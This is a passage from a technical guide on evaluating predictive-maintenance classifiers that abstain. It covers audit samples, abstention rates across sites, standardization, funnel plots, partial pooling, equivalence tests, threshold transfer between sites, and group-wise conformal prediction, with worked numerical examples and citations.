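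$$\text{failures} = \frac{N f}{f + k h}.$$

If $k$ is 5, there are about 29 failures, and if $k$ is 10, about 15. If technicians instead favour machines that are easy to reach and well kept, $k$ could be 0.5, and there would be 200. Arifin and Yusof describe an extension of the method that reports results for a range of ratios, because researchers rarely know the true one. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) studies a similar problem in professional basketball, where the league reviews every foul that referees call but uses an unknown rule to select which non-calls to review. The paper looks for tipping points, the values of the unknown selection rate at which a conclusion would change.

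The machines opened in an audit sample are chosen at random, so $k$ is 1 by design. The 60 machines that technicians chose themselves cannot give a reliable count for the other 540, though those 60 may well contain more failures than a random 60, and opening them may be the better use of a working day.

### What later failure records add

A plant can also wait six months after an abstention and check which of the 600 assets have broken down. This takes little work, covers every asset and may reveal faults that an inspector could not have seen. It also keeps the estimate up to date between audits. But a breakdown in September doesn't prove that the pump was already failing in March, and a routine bearing replacement in April may have removed a fault that nobody noticed.

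The main weakness is that a breakdown is counted only if somebody records it. Suppose two sites each have 100 abstained assets, and 10 at each site fail within six months. Technicians file work orders for 9 of the failures at the first site and 3 at the second. The second site appears three times safer, although the sites differ only in their record-keeping. Poor record-keeping is also a common reason for abstaining, so later records are least complete at the sites where an operator most needs them.

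The Red List has a related problem, because the Data Deficient species that later receive a grade are not a random sample. In an update released after Borgelt and colleagues had trained their classifier, 123 of these species received a grade, and 62 of them (50%) were threatened, which supports the prediction of a high rate. Cazalis and colleagues estimated how likely 6,887 Data Deficient species were to receive a grade if reassessed, using measures of available knowledge, such as recorded sightings, published articles and the remoteness of the species' range. Only 1,907 had a better than even chance. The species graded first therefore tend to be the better-known ones, and the rest may be more or less threatened than they are.

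Indirect evidence can help estimate the missing failures. Cazalis and colleagues report that systematically using indirect information, such as habitat loss, helped reduce the Data Deficient share for birds to 0.4%. A plant could look for breakdowns in spare-part purchases, production stoppages and contractors' invoices. If only 30% of the breakdowns found this way have a work order, the plant can estimate that the 3 recorded failures at the second site represent about 10 real ones. This estimate is still rough, because a technician who repairs a pump with parts already on the shelf may leave no trace in any of these records. When inspections are scarce, the sites with the lowest recording rates should therefore get a larger share of the audit sample.

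## Compare abstention rates across sites and asset types

A company with several plants can compare their abstention rates with little extra work, because the system already logs every "not enough data" answer. The rate depends on each site's equipment and records as well as on how the site is run, and with a hundred machines per site it varies a good deal by chance. A high rate may therefore not mean that a site is badly run, and equal rates may not mean that the classifier works equally well everywhere.

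### What moves the rate besides the classifier

Equipment mix is the most obvious influence on abstention rates. If few valves have sensors, a plant with many valves will have more abstentions than a plant full of pumps. Age can raise or lower the rate, since an old pump has had time to accumulate work orders but may lack modern sensors, while a new one has sensors and almost no history. The way sites file work orders also matters. Suppose two sites carry out the same repairs, but one files a work order for each job and the other files one for each shutdown. A gate that requires three work orders will abstain far more often at the second site.

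The base rate affects some abstention rules more than others. Under a confidence threshold, machines with mild symptoms tend to score in the uncertain middle, so a site with more of them has more abstentions. A gate that counts records isn't affected by a machine's condition unless the fault has interrupted the records.

O'Donncha and colleagues report that the 14 sites in the IBM test differed in sensor coverage, maintenance histories and coding practices, so the stable category shares they found need an explanation.

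Fault prevalence also varies by equipment type. In *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*, Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the output of fault-detection software for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). The data covered 3,660 air handlers, which condition and circulate a building's air, and 53,865 air terminal units, which control the flow into individual zones. On an average day, the software reported at least one fault in 40% of the air handlers and 30% of the terminal units. Sensors were among the components most often at fault in air handlers, and a sensor fault can raise both the base rate and the abstention rate.

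Part of the difference between the two types comes from how many fault types the software can check for in each. *What We Learned From Analyzing 18 Million Rows* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same project, reports an average of 26 applicable fault types for an air handler and 13 for a terminal unit. Air handlers had 2.5 times as many reported faults a month as terminal units (3.0 versus 1.2), but only about 1.25 times as many per applicable fault type.

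Asset type is also only a rough guide to how often a single machine will have a reported fault, since about a third of the units of each type accounted for 80% of the days with one. The figures count faults reported by software, including any false alarms, and the buildings may not be typical.

When a program had no rule for detecting a certain fault, Crowe and colleagues left its equipment out of the figures for that fault instead of counting it as fault-free. A plant should do the same when it compares base rates between asset types.

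### Adjust for the equipment mix

Two sites can have the same overall abstention rate but different rates for every type of equipment. In this invented example, each site has 100 assets.

| | Pumps | Abstained | Valves | Abstained | Total abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 50 | 10 (20%) | 50 | 30 (60%) | 40% |
| Site B | 80 | 36 (45%) | 20 | 4 (20%) | 40% |

The classifier abstains more than twice as often on pumps at site B as at site A, but only a third as often on valves. The totals don't show these differences because they are similar for the two sites.

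*Direct standardization* removes the effect of the mix by asking what each site's rate would be if all sites had the same equipment. Choose a standard mix in which type $t$ makes up a share $w_t$ of the assets, and let $a_{st}$ be the abstention rate for type $t$ at site $s$. Then

$$\text{standardized rate at site } s = \sum_t w_t\, a_{st}.$$

With half pumps and half valves, site A's rate is $0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 40\%$ and site B's is $0.5 \times 45\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 32.5\%$, so site B now appears to have the lower rate.

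That ranking depends on the chosen mix. The two sites together own 130 pumps and 70 valves, and with that mix the abstention rates are 34% for site A and about 36% for site B. With 80% pumps, they are 28% and 40%. Site A has the lower rate only when pumps make up more than about 62% of the mix, because it abstains less often on pumps and site B abstains less often on valves. A single standardized rate can't represent differences that run in opposite directions, so the operator should look at the rates by type first. Standardization is more useful when one site has the higher rate for most types.

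The standardized figures are also subject to chance. The 95% interval for the 7.5-point difference under the equal mix runs from about 6 points in the other direction to 21 points. The differences by asset type are much clearer, at 25 points for pumps (95% interval 9 to 41) and 40 points for valves (18 to 62).

Differences in case mix may explain some of the uneven abstention rates in education. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes models that predict pupils' answers to maths questions and abstain on about 20% of them. The models abstained on 15% to 18% for school years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for years 9 to 11, while rates by gender were all between 19% and 22%. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that older pupils get harder questions. Standardizing the rates by question difficulty would test this. If the explanation is right, most of the gap between year groups should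 disappear.

A company that averages results over its sites faces a similar choice. It can weight every machine equally, which lets the largest plant dominate, or every plant equally, which gives a small workshop as much influence as a refinery. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) compared two prediction methods using three kinds of model. The improvements were smaller when averaged over 76 hospitals than when all patients were pooled, and for one model the difference between the methods changed direction, though possibly by chance. In a further analysis of two of the models, the improvement shrank mostly because gaps in opposite directions at different hospitals had cancelled out in the pooled total, much as they do at sites A and B.

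### Allow for chance with a funnel plot

Suppose a company has 1,500 assets at 14 sites, as in the IBM test, and abstains on 40% of them. (The 40% is only an illustration.) The average site has about 107 assets. If every site had the same true rate $p$, the observed rate at a site with $n$ assets would fall within these limits 95% of the time:

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a site with 107 assets, an abstention rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 9 points. If 14 sites of that size all had the same underlying rate of 40%, their highest and lowest observed rates would still differ by about 16 points on average by chance.

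In a *funnel plot*, each site is a point, with its number of assets on the horizontal axis and its abstention rate on the vertical axis, and the limits are drawn around the overall rate. The limits narrow as sites get larger, which gives the plot its funnel shape. Analysts often add a wider pair of limits, using 3.09 in place of 1.96, that a site with the average rate would cross about once in 500 times.

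| Assets at the site | Inner limits (95%) | Outer limits (99.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21% to 59% | 10% to 70% |
| 107 | 31% to 49% | 25% to 55% |
| 400 | 35% to 45% | 32% to 48% |

A workshop that abstains on 14 of 25 assets (56%) is well within both pairs of limits, while a plant that abstains on 196 of 400 (49%) is outside both. A league table would put the workshop at the top, so an investigator who relied on it would start at the wrong site. Crossing the inner limits is a poor reason to investigate, because with 14 identical sites there is about a 50% chance that at least one will cross them.

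The formula assumes that machines lose their data independently, but they often don't. If ten machines share one network gateway, its failure can push all ten into "not enough data" at once. In the extreme case, where all the machines in each group of ten have enough data or all lack it, 107 machines provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the inner limits widen to about 29 percentage points on either side. If most sites fall outside the limits, an analyst should suspect shared causes like this before concluding that those sites are exceptional.

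A funnel plot of totals also can't detect offsetting differences. If sites A and B abstained on each asset type at their combined rate, their asset mixes would give them rates of 42% and 38%. Both are close enough to the actual 40% that neither site would stand out. A separate plot for each common asset type would help more.

### Use partial pooling for small groups

Abstention rates for each combination of site and asset type are noisy because the 224 combinations (14 sites and 16 asset types) have only about 7 assets each. Even if the true rate were 40% in every combination, about six would have no abstentions by chance, and about four would have abstentions for at least 6 of 7 assets.

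*Partial pooling* moves each cell's rate towards the average for its asset type, and moves it further when the cell has fewer assets. If the classifier abstains on $x$ of $n$ assets in a cell and the average rate is $\bar a$, a simple version is

$$\text{pooled estimate} = \frac{x + m\,\bar a}{n + m}.$$

The average $\bar a$ counts as much as evidence from $m$ assets. With $\bar a = 40\%$ and $m = 20$, a cell with 6 abstentions among 7 assets moves from 86% to 52%, while one with 60 among 70 moves only to 76%. Analysts estimate $m$ from how much the cells differ beyond what chance would produce. The more the true rates differ, the smaller $m$ should be, and $m = 20$ corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in the true rates. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) uses a more elaborate model of the same family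 to compare how well a medical risk score works at 14 centres.

Pooling does not always improve the estimates. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) estimated how often AI systems agreed with a reference reading, separately by institution and medical finding. Its pooling method was no better than the plain counts from each cell. Relying entirely on other sites was much worse. For one model, it would have suggested 97.0% agreement at an institution where the true figure was 60.2%. A cell with 6 abstentions among 7 valves may well be due to chance, but it's also possible that nobody ever connected those valves. Checking seven valves takes an afternoon, so it is better to use the pooled estimates to decide which cells to visit first than to dismiss any of them.

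*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstaining when confidence is low affects small subgroups most, and that checks on broad groups miss this. Its method decides cases from a small subgroup based on the larger groups that contain it, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent verdict. For a rare model of pump, this would mean fewer abstentions, but the verdicts would rest mainly on how other pumps behave.

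### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

A common way to compare sites is to run a significance test and, if it finds no significant difference, report that the system performs consistently. Khosravi, Jagtap and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-institutional grading of Barrett's esophagus dysplasia without stain normalization*, tested software that grades precancerous changes in tissue from the gullet. Its accuracy was 71% on 21 slides from one institution, 89% on 19 slides from another, and 86% and 87% on two larger groups. The test across all four gave a p-value of 0.34, meaning that differences at least this large would be unsurprising if the true accuracies were equal. The abstract describes performance as "consistent across institutions".

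The software may well be consistent, and another measure of its performance varied little between institutions. But an approximate 95% interval for the 18-point difference runs from about 6 points in the opposite direction to 42 points in the observed direction. With about 20 slides at each of the two institutions, the test was unlikely to detect even a serious problem.

An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim that sites are alike. The operator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not change any decision. If a 10-point difference in abstention rates would not alter staffing or inspections, the margin could be 10 points. The operator then calculates a 90% interval for the difference between two sites and declares them equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests,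 each with a 5% error rate.)

This test is hard to pass with few assets. Two sites with 107 assets each fail even if both have an observed rate of 40%, because the interval for the difference extends about 11 points either way. If their true rates are equal, they need about 410 assets each for an 80% chance of passing. A site passes more easily when compared with all the others combined, because the larger group adds little uncertainty. For a site of 107 assets, the interval then extends about 8 points either way, so the site passes if its observed rate is within about 2 points of the rest.

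Many companies will be unable to show either a difference or equivalence. Their reports should say "we cannot yet tell", not "stable". Even passing an equivalence test shows equivalence only for the rate being tested, and sites A and B would pass on their totals if they were large enough.

### When abstaining helps some groups more than others

Even if abstention rates are similar, the benefits of abstaining can be unequal. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five. On celebrity photographs, accuracy fell for the group where the model already did worst. On three other datasets, that group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the last, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another,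 abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst.

In one of the sets with mixed results, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a drain, so a model can learn to detect drains and other devices instead of fluid. It then does worst on patients who have fluid but no device, and who may be undiagnosed and untreated. Jones and colleagues deliberately strengthened this pattern, so that the presence of a device matched the presence of fluid in 90% of the training images. The size of the effect is therefore partly artificial, but a plant could easily have the same problem. If most failing pumps in the training data have an open repair order, a classifier may learn to detect the order instead of the failure, and label a failing pump as healthy with high confidence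 because no technician has visited it.

Abstention can't fix confident mistakes, because it removes the least confident answers first. Suppose a classifier labels a group of 100 machines and gets 40 right. It is unsure about 50 of them, and gets 25 of those right, but gets only 15 right among the 50 it is confident about. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, its accuracy on the machines it still labels falls from 40% to 30%.

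Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a reference that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions evenly across groups. The real models did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. Training a model to do well on its worst group, instead of on average, greatly reduced the problem. That requires knowing each training case's group. Plant operators normally know the site and asset type, but finding enough confirmed failures in each group would be harder.

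#### Rarer cases get fewer verdicts

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods of abstaining. On seven data sets where one class made up at most a quarter of the cases, all but two methods abstained disproportionately on the rarer class. When the methods answered 70% of cases, 11 of the 18 cut the rarer class's share of the answered cases to less than half its share of all cases.

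Failing machines are usually the rarer class. In the invented plant, where 90 of 1,500 assets are failing, a method with this bias would give 1,050 verdicts, at most about 32 of them on failing machines. The other 58 or more failing machines would be labeled "not enough data". At least 13% of the machines with that label would be failing, compared with 6% in the whole plant. The sepsis model COMPOSER showed the opposite bias, so an operator can't assume either pattern without an audit. The two exceptions among the 18 kept the rarer class's share roughly constant. Their developers designed them to preserve the ranking of rare and common cases instead of minimizing the error rate, and that goal may suit a plant better.

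#### More even abstention can cost accuracy

Later work is consistent with these results. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in groups with little training data, so abstention can widen existing gaps. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) examined whether the choice of confidence score could remedy this. They used three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions, and set one threshold for all groups so that each model answered about 80% of images.

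On pictures of birds against land or water, models usually decide whether to answer by the difference in match strength between the top two labels. With this score, coverage (the share of pictures answered) was 13 to 22 points lower in the least-answered group than overall. Using the strength of the best match alone narrowed this gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second data set, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, this second score narrowed the gap for only two of the three models and raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points.

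Sahoo and colleagues compared the alternative score with a confidence score that had random noise added, a test that every claim of "fairer" abstention should have to pass. Adding noise also evens out abstention between groups, because the noise doesn't depend on group, but it makes the score worse at finding errors. For one model on the second data set, the alternative score did no better than the noisy one. They also prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. Two sites with equal abstention rates at one threshold may therefore have different rates at another.

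### What a high, low or uniform rate can mean

Each pattern has several explanations, and most need only one further figure to check.

| Abstention rate | Possible explanation | Figure to check |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sensors or records are missing | Share of assets that lack each required item |
| High | A gate demands records that this asset type never has | Abstention rate among assets that engineers consider well documented |
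| High | Many machines are in borderline condition | Share of abstentions caused by a low score and not by a missing item |
| Low | The site keeps good records | Failure rate among "normal" assets in an audit sample |
| Low | The system fills gaps with default values | Share of "normal" verdicts that lack an essential measurement |
| Uniform | The sites are alike | Rates by asset type, with an equivalence test |
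| Uniform | Differences between asset types cancel out | Rates by asset type |
| Uniform | Abstentions are close to random | Abstention rates for assets with complete and incomplete records |
| Uniform | Each site has its own threshold, set to produce the same rate | The threshold in use at each site |

Developers usually set a threshold by choosing a target coverage and finding the confidence score that produces it on a sample of cases, as Pugnana and colleagues describe. If a supplier repeats this at each site with a target of 60%, the classifier will abstain on about 40% of assets at every site, whatever the quality of the records. At a site with excellent records, it will then withhold verdicts it could safely give. It will also clear machines at a site with dead sensors, even though it has almost no data on them.

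Only the audit sample among these checks shows how many failures a site is missing. Two sites might each abstain on 43 of 107 assets for the same innocent reason, with 1 failing machine among the 43 at one site and 5 at the other. If the company allocates inspections by abstention rate, both sites will get the same number.

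## Test whether the thresholds overfit the sites they were set on

A threshold *overfits* the sites an operator used to choose it if it gives worse results at other sites. Worse results can be more missed failures, more needless abstentions or both.

Some overfitting occurs even when all sites are alike. Suppose a classifier gives each pump a risk score and clears every pump below a threshold. The operator sets the threshold at the lowest score among the 6 failing pumps at one site, so the classifier clears none of them. A failing pump at an identical new site is equally likely to take any of the 7 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 7 chance of scoring below the other six and being cleared. The operator sees no misses at the first site, but the expected miss rate at the new one is 14%. With $n$ failing pumps at the first site, the expected rate is $1/(n+1)$, or about 1% for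 90 pumps. Differences between sites, such as older sensors or sparser records, usually raise it further.

### Why stable category shares are weak evidence

O'Donncha and colleagues cite the stable shares as evidence against overfitting, but those shares may come from sites they used to develop the system. They refined their prompts using disagreements between the language model and the fixed rules. If any of those disagreements came from the 14 sites, the results there partly reflect the tuning.

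Equal abstention rates can also hide different failure rates. If two sites each abstain on 40% of their assets, the failure rate among abstained cases could be 1% at the first, where most are standby pumps with short histories, and 8% at the second, where most are neglected assets. An operator who set the threshold at the first site would have learned to treat thin records as harmless.

A proper test therefore needs three figures from each site: the abstention rate, the number of failing machines the classifier cleared, and the number of failing machines on which it abstained, which can be estimated by auditing a sample of those cases.

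### Leave one site out

1. Remove all of one site's data, including any that developers used to train the classifier, refine its prompts or calculate the fleet averages that fill gaps.
2. Choose the thresholds again on the other 13 sites, using the same written procedure as before.
3. Apply them unchanged to the held-out site and record the three figures.
4. Repeat for every site. Compare each site's figures with the ones it gets when its own data help to choose the thresholds.

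The last comparison keeps the site fixed, so a gap suggests overfitting rather than a site where failures are harder to find.

*Cyst-X* (2025) tested AI systems that grade the risk of pancreatic cysts on MRI scans. The researchers chose thresholds at six medical centres to catch as many high-risk cases as possible while keeping specificity at 90% or more, then applied them at a seventh. For one model at one held-out centre, specificity was 92.4% and accuracy 85.6%, but sensitivity was only 12.5%. These percentages are consistent with the model catching 2 of 16 high-risk cases. The 95% interval for 2 in 16 is about 2% to 38%, so a model with reasonable sensitivity would be unlikely to do this badly by chance.

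A threshold can fail at a new site even when the model's scores still rank cases well. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on chest X-rays from one US hospital, set thresholds there and tested them on X-rays from Stanford. One model's sensitivity to edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or 1 of 121 cases. Its AUC for edema stayed above 0.82, so it still ranked most X-rays with edema above most of those without, but almost all the scores had moved below the old threshold. Sensitivity rose for some other findings, so an average over all findings would have hidden part of the problem.

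#### Tests that sound similar

Testing thresholds on separate cases from the same source does not show whether they will work at a new hospital. *CARE-X* (2026), which describes an AI system for reading chest X-rays, first chose thresholds on the same 1,047 images it used for evaluation. It then repeated the analysis with separate images for choosing and testing, and no result changed by more than 3.8 percentage points. That is reassuring about new patients from the same source.

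Holding out machines does not test performance at new sites either. In *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance*, Poland, Ravi and Helian (2026) predicted faults up to 30 days ahead on 72 similar machines in nine factories. They kept each machine's data in only one of the training, validation and test sets, but spread the factories across all three. At 30 days the system caught 80% of the cases in which a fault followed. The researchers state that this does not establish its performance at an unseen site. A supplier who reports "multi-site validation" should be equally clear.

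#### Limits of the test

The held-out site may resemble the others too closely. *Domain-Adapted Power Curve for Cross-Farm Applications* (2026) notes that when researchers leave out one turbine on a wind farm, others still stand close to it. The paper therefore includes a harder test with a gap of about 2 km, but concedes that even this is not like moving to another farm. If five of a company's 14 plants share a maintenance contractor, it is better to leave out all five together.

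The test also depends on knowing which machines at the held-out site were failing. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) tested its models only on solar heating systems that were not used in training. Before the test, two of the manufacturer's engineers changed the labels of 2,170 days from fault-free to faulty. About 89% of those days came from five systems with long-running faults that the built-in fault detection had missed. With the old labels, a model would have scored well for classifying those days as normal. Early versions of the study's models helped select the days for review, so days with faults that those models miss may still be labeled fault-free.

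### Hold out asset types and later periods

The same procedure works for equipment. An evaluator can remove every valve from the data, choose the thresholds on the other asset types, and apply them to the valves. This simulates a plant buying a type of machine that is new to the system. More abstentions are acceptable, and may be exactly what the operator wants, but the system should not clear more failing machines. The result can depend heavily on which type is left out, so a system that handles an unfamiliar pump may still fail on a compressor.

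To test whether the thresholds hold over time, an evaluator can choose them on older records and apply them to newer ones. Random splits don't test this because they put recent readings in the tuning data. Poland and colleagues list wear, lubricant changes, tooling drift and changes of material among the reasons the link between sensor readings and faults shifts over time. Maintenance practice changes too. If a site starts filing one work order per shutdown, a sensible record-count threshold can suddenly become a bad one.

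The two periods need a gap between them. If a machine counts as failing when it breaks down within six months of the verdict, verdicts from June depend on breakdowns up to December, so the test period should begin in January. Otherwise the same breakdown can be used both to choose the threshold and to test it. One later period is also only one test, and results from a year with few breakdowns may be of little use for predicting the next year's.

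### Apply each site's threshold at every other site

Leaving out one site at a time shows how a shared threshold performs at each site. Setting a threshold at each site separately and applying it unchanged at all the others shows whether the sites need different thresholds.

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) ran this test on four AI models that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. They chose thresholds to catch 95% of cases in one collection of images, then applied those thresholds to other collections. The table below shows the results for MedSigLIP, a medical model from Google, with sensitivity followed by specificity in each cell.

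| Threshold set on | Applied to Shenzhen | Applied to Montgomery | Applied to TBX11K validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBX11K training images (0.226) | 87.2%, 74.5% | 91.4%, 93.8% | 92.0%, 48.4% |
| Shenzhen (0.174) | 95% by design, 52.1% | 94.8%, 80.0% | 97.5%, 31.1% |

Within a column, the images and the model stay the same and only the threshold changes. The Shenzhen threshold is lower, so it detects more tuberculosis in every column but also raises more false alarms. Low sensitivity across a row suggests that the row's threshold is too strict for the other sites. Poor results down a whole column suggest that the classifier itself performs poorly at that site, which a threshold from another site will not fix.

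Across all four models, thresholds set on the TBX11K training images kept 95% sensitivity in only 4 of 16 transfers. Two of those 4 came from a general-purpose model that labelled nearly every image as tuberculosis, with specificity of 4.3% and 2.6%. A transfer table that lists only misses would have made that model look dependable. A plant's transfer table should therefore also give the abstention rate and the number of false alarms in each cell.

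Counting passes is crude when there are few cases. MedSigLIP failed at Montgomery with 94.8%, or 55 of 58 patients' images, and would have passed with one more detection. A table for 14 sites has 196 cells, each with about 6 failures if the company has 90 in total. Merging the sites into three or four groups is better for measuring misses. The full table is still useful for abstention rates, which can be measured without any failures.

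#### One threshold for all, or one for each

If thresholds transfer badly, the operator may be tempted to use the most cautious one everywhere. But a threshold that is cautious about false alarms can be careless about failures. *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026) calculated a separate alarm threshold for each of seven wind turbines and applied the largest to all of them. In one simulated scenario the false-alarm rate was only about 0.08%, but the method missed 3 of 9 faults, and the study names the shared threshold as one cause of its reduced sensitivity. (With 9 faults, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 7% to 70%.)

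Local thresholds can also go wrong. *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared an automatic threshold-setting method with thresholds that researchers picked using the test data. The two gave similar results on most machines, but on some the automatic threshold was too high and missed anomalies. A threshold picked on the test data is an unfair standard for a real plant, but it shows how much better the same scores could have performed.

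A site that sets its own threshold should hold back some data to check it. *TRUST* (2026), which covers software that dismisses low-risk breast cancer scans, did this on data from a new source. It chose the threshold on 20% of the cases, fixed it, and measured missed cancers once on the other 80%, with an exact upper confidence limit. This design needs many positive cases. At a site with 107 assets and 6 failures, 20% of the data would contain about one failing machine.

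### Move the threshold slightly

One way to test this is to raise and lower the threshold in small steps and plot the number of abstentions and the number of failing machines cleared at each step. If both curves are nearly flat around the chosen value, the exact choice matters little. A steep jump there means many machines are close to the threshold, and a small change in record-keeping could move them all across it.

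Two sites can abstain equally often at the current threshold but very differently at another. Suppose each site has 107 assets and abstains on 30 of them when the gate requires at least three work orders. If the gate requires four, one site abstains on 36 and the other on 64, because the second site's technicians file few work orders and 34 of its assets have exactly three.

How large a change counts as "slight" should depend on how uncertain the threshold is. An evaluator can estimate this uncertainty by drawing a new set of tuning assets at random from the old one, allowing repeats, choosing the threshold again, and doing this 1,000 times. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, used this method on software that suggests a biopsy, suggests no biopsy or sends the image to a radiologist. In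 one of their five data splits, the software suggested no biopsy when the probability of cancer was below 1%, and the interval for that cut-off ran from 0.9% to 27%. Across the five splits, the cut-off ranged from 1% to 38%, although all the images came from one data set. The tuning data contained few low-risk images, so a handful of them could determine the cut-off.

It is best to change one threshold at a time, because plotting only the nominal setting can hide the effect of other thresholds. When Sadib and colleagues applied their software to a second data set, the version designed to let 80% of images past its uncertainty check sent 63% to a radiologist. The version designed to let 90% past sent more, 74%, because its probability cut-offs also differed.

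This test takes little work, but its results apply only to the sites in the data. A curve can be flat at the wrong level, and with 6 failures at a site, the curve of misses has only 6 steps.

### Remove evidence from well-documented assets

A classifier that handles thin records properly should become less likely to clear a machine as evidence about that machine disappears. An operator can check this directly.

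1. Choose machines with complete records whose condition engineers have confirmed. Include as many failing ones as possible.
2. Delete one kind of evidence, such as the vibration readings or all but two work orders. Do this at the source, before any program fills the gap.
3. Run the classifier again and count how many answers change to "not enough data" and how many to "normal".
4. Repeat with other kinds of evidence and with combinations, at every site.

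For a failing machine, "needs attention" is still a good answer if the remaining records support it, and "not enough data" is acceptable if somebody will follow it up. Changing the answer to "normal" is always a defect, because the machine has not changed. For a healthy machine, "normal" is acceptable only if the remaining records satisfy the written evidence rule. In the Mayo Clinic radiotherapy study, one router still passed 61% of intact outlines after researchers hid the outlines' measurements.

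The deletions should imitate how each site loses data. If dead sensors at all the tuning sites went silent, the developers may never have seen a dead sensor that keeps repeating its last value, a failure that could be common at a fifteenth site.

This test is especially useful at small sites because it doesn't need many failures. A plant with 6 failing machines may have 80 well-documented ones, and each can supply several test cases. If removing the vibration data from 100 different machines doesn't wrongly move any of them to "normal," the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of such errors at about 3%.

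But machines with good records may differ from those without them. Deleting readings from a well-kept pump's record does not reproduce the condition of a neglected pump, so the test cannot estimate the failure rate among abstained cases. It shows only whether missing evidence makes the classifier more likely to give the safe answer.

### Calibrate by group with conformal prediction

The usual guarantee of conformal prediction limits errors only on average, so they may fall mostly on failing machines or on one site. Group-wise calibration compares the new machine only with past machines from the same group. To test the label "failing" for a pump at site $g$, the program uses only the $k$ past failing pumps from that site:

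$$p_g(\text{failing}) = \frac{\#\{\text{past failing pumps at } g \text{ at least as strange as the new one}\}+1}{k+1}$$

The program rules out "failing" if this value is at or below the chosen error level $\varepsilon$. On average, it wrongly rules out "failing" for at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the failing pumps at that site. This limit is much closer to what an operator wants than a limit on errors of all kinds.

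This requires more data. The minimum value of $1/(k+1)$ now depends only on the number of past failures in the group, and if there are too few, the program can never clear a machine. The last column of this table assumes that 6% of assets are failing.

| Error level for failing machines | Past failures needed in each group | Assets needed to supply them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 67 |
| 10% | 9 | 150 |
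| 5% | 19 | 317 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,650 |

A site with 6 past failures can support an error level as low as 14.3%, the same 1 in 7 as in the opening example. At 5%, the classifier would have to flag or abstain on every machine there.

Even 19 failures are a bare minimum, because the cut-off then depends on the strangest one. The error rate averages 5% over many possible sets of 19, but a particular set has about a 14% chance ($0.9^{19}$) of producing a true error rate above 10%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues explain that the guarantee for a fixed calibration set must also state the confidence that this set delivers the promised error rate. To be 90% confident of an error rate of at most 5%, a group needs at least 45 past failures.

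All of this assumes exchangeability within each group. A new site has no past failures, so it has no guarantee. The operator could pool the 90 failures from all 14 sites and calibrate at 5%, but the guarantee would then apply to the pooled sites as a whole, and the 4 or 5 expected errors could all occur at one site. An extension called conformal risk control can limit the average of a chosen loss instead of the error rate. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) suggests applying it to a loss that counts abstentions as well as errors, which would suit a maintenance team, but conformal risk control also assumes exchangeability.

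When the data change, a good average can hide poor results for some categories. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) calibrated image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on sketches, aiming for label sets that contained the true label 90% of the time. Abstaining whenever a set held more than five labels brought that rate back to 88% to 90% on the remaining images, which were 47% to 74% of the total. For the worst categories, only an idealized "oracle" method raised the rate much, and only to about 75%.

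### What happens to abstention when the data shift

A classifier sometimes abstains more at an unfamiliar site, as an operator might hope. Sadib and colleagues designed one version of their thyroid software to let half the images past its uncertainty check. On a second data set, with the thresholds unchanged, only 20.5% passed, and the software sent 83.7% of all images to a radiologist. It suggested no biopsy for just 6 of 614 images. None of the 6 showed a cancer, but so small a sample is compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

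The version built for an 80% target is easier to compare across the two data sets. The share of images sent to review rose from 31% to 63%, while the share of cancers for which the software suggested a biopsy fell from 80% to 58%. The software cleared no cancers in the new data, so a radiologist who read every deferred image could still find the rest. If nobody at a plant read the deferred cases, 42% of the failures would be silent false negatives. Part of the shift came from how researchers had cropped the images. Two plants can similarly produce different records from identical pumps.

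Classifiers can also fail to abstain when the data changes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compared classifiers with an ideal one that always abstains on its own errors first. The gap widened as the researchers made the test data less like the training data, and they concluded that such changes make classifiers confidently wrong. Their tests included cancer detection on tissue images from a different hospital system.

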